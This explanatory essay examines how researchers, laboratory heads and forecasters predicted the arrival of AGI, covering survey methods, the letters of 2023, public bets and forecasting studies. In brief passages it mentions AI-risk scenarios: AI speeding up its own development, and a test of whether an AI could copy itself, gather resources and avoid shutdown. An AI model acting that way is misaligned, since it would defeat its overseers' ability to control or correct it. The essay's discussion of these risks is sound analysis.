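Such an average may not match any researcher's view. If half the researchers give HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other half give it 20%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. The average would also be 50% if every researcher said 50%, so readers can't tell from the average whether researchers confidently disagree or are all unsure.

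The two situations can be separated with a little algebra. Write pᵢ for one researcher's probability and p̄ for the average. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side measures the total uncertainty in the group's forecast. The first term on the right measures how unsure the individual researchers are, and the variance measures how far they disagree. For the split group, the equation is 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09, so disagreement accounts for 36% of the uncertainty, compared with none in the unanimous group.

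The date for a 10% chance is even easier to misread. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine were certain that it would take longer, the average for 2027 would be 10%, but the median researcher would put the chance at zero. An early date can therefore come from a small, confident minority. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each response and how to combine the curves. Different choices would give different headline dates from the same answers.

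Researchers in the surveys disagreed with one another and were each unsure of their own forecasts. AI Impacts wrote that individuals "disagreed a lot" about high-level machine intelligence. Their views had not converged by 2023. The margin of error around the combined forecast was narrower than in 2022 only because more people answered, which makes an average more precise.

The researchers' answers about risk show more clearly how uncertain individuals were. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Many of the same researchers could therefore accurately be described both as optimists and as worried about extinction.

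Researchers also seem to underestimate how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% said "not much".

### Why the same researchers gave dates decades apart

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions measure the same beliefs, so the answers should have matched. But respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts gave the two versions equal weight in its published date of 2047, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

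This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that attracted so much attention. The shift still appears real, because even the slower 2023 version was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

AI Impacts found a much bigger gap when it asked some researchers about occupations instead of tasks. It defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when this is true of every occupation. As with HLMI, the question was about feasibility and ignored any inherent advantage of being human. In 2023 the combined forecast gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

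The two dates seem incompatible. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it wasn't peculiar to one survey.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They may also have been more likely to include physical work when they read "occupations" than when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instructions. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

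Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, their own line of work, as the last to be automated. They may have had good reasons, since they know those jobs best, but people probably find it easier to see the difficulties in their own work than in other people's.

The dates are therefore not very reliable. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical and any distortion should affect each year's answers in a similar way. After ChatGPT, researchers clearly expected both HLMI and full automation sooner, and the forecast for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. But their answers don't show whether 2047 or 2116 was the better guess.

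### Who answered, and who counts as an expert

In 2023 AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 15% of them replied. A low response rate can skew the results if those who reply think differently from those who don't. For example, if half the respondents were worried about AI, but worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, only a third of all researchers would be worried.

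AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that, to limit this problem, the group wrote to each author individually, offered payment, and called the subject "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of human control. The median for all respondents was also 5%, which is good evidence that the figure was not produced by campaigners.

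Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, but they replied at only 84% of the average rate. More answers from them would have made the combined date earlier, so this known bias ran in the opposite direction from the one critics feared. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, found that most groups replied at similar rates. But researchers who replied may still have differed in opinion from those who didn't, in ways unrelated to country, sex or type of employer.

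Selection also happens before researchers are invited to a survey, because people who expect little progress in AI tend not to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

The survey respondents may not be the right experts to ask. People who publish at AI conferences know how AI systems work, but predicting a technology decades ahead is a different skill, which also requires judgments about investment, regulation and the supply of computer chips. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. Most respondents probably knew little about the unreleased models that had impressed the well-connected people Roose spoke to in 2022.

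In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing, understand language in some non-trivial sense. This question divided Marcus, Bender and LeCun from their opponents. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that such a model could, so nearly half the field was close to Bender's position shortly before ChatGPT's release. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, though respondents had guessed that 47% would.

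Many researchers still doubted scaling after much stronger models had been released. In a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, as Voss reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026). The question was about the method rather than the timing, although people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a better approach next year could be among the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030.

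### Those who changed their minds in 2023

The best-known change of view came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Two days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

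Hinton explained his reasons to MIT Technology Review. The largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections and the brain had about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He concluded that computers might have a better way of learning than the brain. Alexander had used similar figures in 2022 to argue that language models reasoned badly because they were still small, whereas Hinton was struck by how much they had learned despite their size. Hinton also pointed out that thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people cannot do.

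One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its store of facts may come from the amount of material rather than a better way of learning. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction as much language. Hinton's point about sharing is stronger because it follows from how digital networks work.

Bengio, who leads a large AI institute in Montreal, wrote on his blog in August 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043, with 90% confidence. Hinton had given the same range with much less confidence. That autumn, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. HLMI is a harder standard than human-level mental ability, but Bengio probably still expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

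LeCun, who worked in the same research tradition as Hinton, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and argued that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real possibility of much longer. Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years would cover most of that range. They disagreed much more about whether language models would lead to human-level AI, and whether it could be controlled, than about when it might arrive.

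In May 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, with a list of tests that included understanding a film or a novel. Musk did not accept, and his "dangerously strong" post that December did not repeat the date. Marcus's verdict on his own predictions showed that GPT-4's success in exams had not changed his mind.

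Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focused more on the evidence than on dates. In Science in July 2023, she argued that exams designed for people may measure something different when a machine takes them. A model trained on similar questions may pass a law exam without being able to apply the law to a new case, as a person who passes usually can. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun had argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research does not pose an existential threat.

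### What the two letters of 2023 showed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Musk and Marcus. Hinton, Altman and LeCun did not.

Views on how near AGI was did not determine who signed the letter. Marcus did not expect AGI soon, but he signed because he thought unreliable systems used by millions of people could do serious harm. Hinton had drastically shortened his forecast but did not sign. Bender and three researchers who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of language models criticised the letter in a joint reply. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and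 the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman, whose company was building the systems in question, also opposed the letter, but for almost the opposite reason.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the second document, a single sentence. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to those of pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hinton and Altman signed, along with Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun again did not. More industry leaders may have been willing to support this statement because it didn't commit their companies to any specific action, while a pause would have stopped their work.

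Together the letters showed that worry about extreme risks had spread beyond a small group of outsiders. They could not show how common it was, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. The statement of May 2023 also contained no date or probability, so someone who expected HLMI in 2080 and put the risk at 5% could sign it without contradiction. The survey of October 2023 partly measured how common the worry was. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

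Researchers in that survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may since have shifted towards caution. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### What forecasters said in 2026

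The most detailed recent forecasts come from the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

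Experts and superforecasters both thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it does, the median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. On the same assumption, experts gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

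Without that assumption, the dates are later. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives the experts' estimates as roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but 2050 is clearly earlier than the date by which experts think AGI will probably exist.

The wording also gave forecasters a reason to choose later dates, because they were estimating when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. If a system met the definition in 2040 but most panelists needed five years to be convinced, the correct answer would be 2045. The delay might be long, since people have argued for years about whether existing models understand anything.

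A similar question had already caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first report, gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic noticed that respondents had forecast what panelists would later say about the speed of progress, rather than the speed itself, and the institute changed its description of the result.

The panel's date for AGI looks surprisingly late, because it falls after 2047, the date researchers gave for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts forecast. The panel's AGI is much easier to achieve than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress. The wording about agreement may explain some of the difference, and so may the use of the median person's answer instead of an average of curves. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers,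 who may give more weight to obstacles outside the laboratory.

The panel's experts thought there was an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. They expected general agreement that AGI exists to come about twenty years later, which suggests that many of them regard success on well-defined tasks as a small part of professional work.

They also expected AI to have large effects well before then. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies. Electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture is at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Among those who had also answered in mid-2025, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.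 They agreed more on the most likely outcome, but each still thought very different ones were possible.

Experts sometimes disagreed widely on narrower questions. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

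Other forecasters have also moved to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. In August 2026 he gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, he and his co-authors concluded that this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had moved their forecast by more than a year within three months, largely because of one estimate with a wide margin of error.

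| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years |
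| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

These dates differ partly because the definitions do. Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. That is a lower standard than the panel's, which requires beating nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation, so 2027 and 2050 could both be right. A superhuman AI researcher might also fall short of the panel's standard if, for example, it were very bad at selling houses.

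This explanation doesn't work for Hassabis, who really does disagree with most of the panel about the future. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. Few professionals could pass such a test, yet Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human abilities before 2030.

The laboratory heads know about models that outsiders have not seen, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they also run companies whose value depends on such forecasts. Legg's forecast is harder to attribute to current marketing because in 2011, long before his company had language models to sell, he was already predicting human-level AI for the late 2020s.

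The sceptics of 2026, including LeCun, mostly dispute that language models are the way to reach AGI. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, goes further. He argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years, and Voss reports that the comment was circulating again in 2026. If Chollet is right, large investments in bigger language models delay AGI, whereas Hassabis and Legg would see them as a reason to expect it soon.

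## How to judge a disagreement about how near AI is

Hassabis expects AGI before 2030, about twenty years sooner than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Nobody outside the laboratories can check such forecasts directly. Readers in December 2022 couldn't check what Musk, Altman and their critics said either, but they could still work out how much ChatGPT should change their own view of how near strong AI was, and how much weight to give each speaker.

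### How far ChatGPT should have moved anyone

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once someone has learned a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose, for illustration, that two people each start with a 20% probability that AGI will arrive by December 2032. Both think that if AGI is that close, a chatbot as good as ChatGPT was 90% likely to appear in late 2022. They disagree about how likely such a chatbot was if AGI is further away.

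Suppose two people each put the chance that dangerously strong AI is near at 20%, and both think something like ChatGPT had a 90% chance of appearing if it is. They disagree about the chance of ChatGPT appearing if such AI is not near. One is a specialist who had used GPT-3 and expected something like ChatGPT in either case. She puts that chance at 60%, so her forecast rises from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. The other had never used anything better than a shop's customer-service bot. He puts it at 20%, so his forecast rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 53%.

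The effect of evidence on a forecast depends on how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That ratio is 1.5 for the specialist and 4.5 for the newcomer. Marcus would put it close to 1, because he thinks a method that never leads to AGI would produce fluent pastiche anyway. If the chance of seeing the evidence under a false hypothesis is 85% instead of 60%, the forecast rises only from 20% to 21%.

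The newcomer knew less but ended up expecting AGI more because the specialist's 20% already included what she had learned from GPT-3. Suppose GPT-3 was three times as likely if AGI was near as if it was not. Then she must have started at about 8% before 2020, well below the newcomer. If she had started at 20% as he did, GPT-3 would have raised her forecast to 43% and ChatGPT would have raised it to 53%, the same as his. People who start with the same forecast and see the same evidence should end with the same forecast, whether they see the evidence in two steps or one. A newcomer's shock in December 2022 was therefore no reason to hold a higher forecast than a specialist with the same starting point.

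ChatGPT's popularity made investors more likely to pay for bigger models. This gave even specialists who found the program unremarkable some reason to expect faster progress, although its popularity was not evidence of what the model could do.

### What a passing deadline does to a forecast

Suppose someone in December 2022 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and assumed the chance was the same each year until it arrived. The yearly chance h then satisfies (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, so h is about 6.7%. Four years later AGI has not arrived and six years remain, so the chance that it arrives by the original deadline is 1 − 0.933⁶, or 34%.

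A person can consistently say in both 2022 and 2026 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, as long as they admit that the date has moved from 2032 to 2036.

A constant yearly chance doesn't describe most people's views well, though, since hardly anyone in 2022 thought AGI was as likely in 2023 as in 2031. If 10 points of the 50% were for the first four years and 40 for the last six, four years without AGI would lower the forecast only to 40/90, or 44%.

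Progress short of AGI also counts as evidence. The progress of the past four years would bring the 34% back up to 50% if it were about twice as likely to happen if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it does not. Someone impressed by the mathematics and hacking results could easily believe that, but LeCun would not, because he thinks language models were always going to do well in those fields.

Musk has moved his dates without this kind of explanation. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the old prediction with a later date. The two claims are worded differently, and by 2026 Musk had much stronger models to point to. But a guess with a deadline 20 months away is confident,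 and if it fails, the forecaster ought to explain what he got wrong before making another.

### Bets with agreed tests

A bet makes both sides state in advance what would settle their disagreement. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 and defined AGI as any flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Legg, who helped to popularise the term, said he was happy with the definition.

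Marcus turned the definition into five tests for 2029. An AI would have to explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would win if AI passed three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three.

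The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others soon raised the pool to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should either accept the bet or admit that his pronouncements were hunches. Musk did not reply, and according to Marcus, he also ignored two later offers of $1 million. His silence is weak evidence about what he believes. The money would mean nothing to him and a public defeat would be embarrassing, so he might have ignored the offer even if he was sure of winning.

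He may have passed up a good bet. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, also shows that users gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of Marcus's earlier tests before 2030.

On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, accepted a bet from Marcus on a harder set of tests. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms and lists ten tasks, none of them physical. Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. The work must not need ten completely separate systems, and each task should take no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result, with broad discretion.

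If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those stakes Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%, so we can infer from the terms that Brundage is very confident, but almost nothing about Marcus's confidence. Both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so they are risking only the choice of charity and their reputations. An early Metaculus forecast by 54 people put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

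The standings below are judgements, since the judges have until after the deadline to rule.

| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Within reach, but reliability is uncertain |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without hallucinations | Doubtful |
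| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Within reach if the system checks its citations |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Within reach, but hard to verify |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Not met |
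| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Arguably met in mathematics |
| Translate written mathematical proofs into checkable form | Probably met |

Brundage's case is strongest in mathematics. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help. The best system solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for $36. These problems already had solutions of at most 12 pages, so the test measured research skill rather than the ability to change a field. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem is a stronger candidate for the discovery task, but the judges would have to decide whether a great theorem is "paradigm-shifting". The proof-translation task has become easier to judge because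 the terms now specify 20 papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries. The AI must translate all 20 correctly.

Reviewers in First Proof also thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, a weakness that is relevant to the biographies and the briefs. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. That falls far short of learning a new game in an afternoon, and *Pokémon Red* dates from 1996, so Claude's training data probably included guides to it.

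Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. If it fails at both the books and the screenplays, it must do all the other eight. Even with an independent 90% chance on each, he would win only 43% of the time. His real chance is higher, because one improvement in reliability would help with several tasks at once, but it still looks well short of 91%.

If Marcus wins the bet, that won't show that AGI is far off. The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't agree that seven would be evidence against it. Failing some of the tasks doesn't rule out general intelligence, since very few people could write a prize-winning novel and nobody could do all ten tasks.

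Settling a bet by a public statistic avoids arguments over terms like "Oscar-calibre". *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager agreed in August on whether US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The break-even probability is 20%, which suggests that the first group thinks the chance of such growth is higher than that and the second thinks it is lower.

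Explosive growth is a clear measure, but AGI could exist for years before producing it. People who expect such growth also have less to gain from a bet, because they might already be rich by the time they won. Neither this bet nor Marcus's bet would show whether AI is dangerous, so neither could settle whether Altman was right about cybersecurity.

### What a forecaster's position is worth

Wadhwa and Marcus suspected that Musk's forecasts helped Tesla by drawing attention away from the faults in its self-driving software. Altman also had a reason to say that strong AI was near, since OpenAI needed investors, and even warning that AI is dangerous promotes it as powerful. The sceptics have interests too. Marcus sells books and writes a newsletter on the faults of AI, and LeCun has a company to promote.

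A speaker's stake in a claim makes it weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive would say "AGI is close" 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought it 20% likely should raise that only to 22% after hearing him. If the speaker had the same knowledge but no stake, and would say it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not, the listener should raise it to 60%. For the same reason, statements against a speaker's interest deserve more attention. Altman's warning that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" could only have driven customers away from OpenAI, so it was better evidence about the product than his praise would have been.

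Early access to new models does seem to help insiders predict progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The same record can look terrible if predictions that come true late count as misses, as they do in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It marks only one of five settled predictions as correct, and the misses include forecasts by Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The website also chooses the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

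Inside knowledge is most useful for predicting the period it covers. Someone who has used next year's model knows a good deal about AI next year, but has little advantage over outsiders in predicting AI in 2032. In December 2022, Altman's access to GPT-4 therefore supported his claim that strong AI was "close" more than it supported his remark about AGI in the next decade.

Experts have a poor record in political forecasting. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for about two decades and found that they did little better than chance. He had begun because eminent analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War. Expertise seems to have been more useful in forecasting AI, at least recently. In Todd's comparison, AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, but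 they did better than superforecasters with no background in the field. Expertise in AI therefore deserves some weight, but it doesn't help a reader choose between Hinton and LeCun, who share a prize for the same work.

A track record is better evidence than a professional title if the old questions resemble the new one. In 2015 Musk said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and according to Marcus he repeated much the same forecast every year until 2022. That is a reason to expect AI later than Musk predicts, though a car is harder to perfect than software that needs to work only some of the time. Marcus's record varies by subject. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he could fairly point to his forecasts about unreliability, and he conceded that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors' willingness to fund OpenAI. Todd notes that in 2025 Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy"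 a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics that turned out to be right. Marcus is a better guide to whether a model will make things up than to how well it will do on problems with checkable answers.

### When opponents search for the question that divides them

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current forecast, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their forecasts must be identical. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this seldom resolves disagreements in practice, because people rarely start with the same probabilities and it is hard to be sure that everyone's stated forecast is honest.

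The Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when real people discuss such a disagreement. In its tournament from June to October 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's mind. Critics suspected that the participants had not understood one another, so the institute ran a longer and more intensive study in April and May 2023.

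For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern. Over eight weeks, members of the two groups argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

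The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A crux needs to be informative and likely enough to matter. Suppose a worried person gives catastrophe a 25% chance, and there is a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. Her forecast would drop to 6.2% if the discovery happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts must average 25%, because if she expected to become less worried on average, she should already be less worried.

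The sceptics and the worried participants hardly converged. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's probability fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the political response to AI after GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

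The most useful result for the 2022 dispute is that both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Over the next thousand years, though, they gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. People who seem to be arguing about whether powerful AI is coming may really disagree about how quickly the world changes once it exists.

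The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so it cannot show how most experts would respond to such a discussion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, also recommended most of the worried participants. But even scientists who plan research with their opponents often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

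Narrower questions can work better. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, run with the institute, in which eight people with experience of AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for at least two years before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, and most of the disagreement disappeared.

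Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and the gap remained even on the assumption that progress became ten times as fast. With so few people, these medians could easily change, but the pattern matches the 2023 study. A test of AI's research skills could settle much of the argument about the speed of progress without changing the argument about danger.

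### Whether AI forecasters can settle it

An AI forecaster might seem a better judge than any of these people, because it has no career to protect and has time to read everything. AI systems now come close to the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

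Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 50. Superforecasters and the best AI systems are therefore closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score.

One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has its own interest here, objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans "left the track two years ago". Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the systems are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 entrants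 had reliably beaten that price by August, so a program that copied it would have been hard to beat.

A direct contest between people and bots gives firmer evidence. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions at Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had doubted that language models could compete, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind, although he now works with a company that builds such systems.

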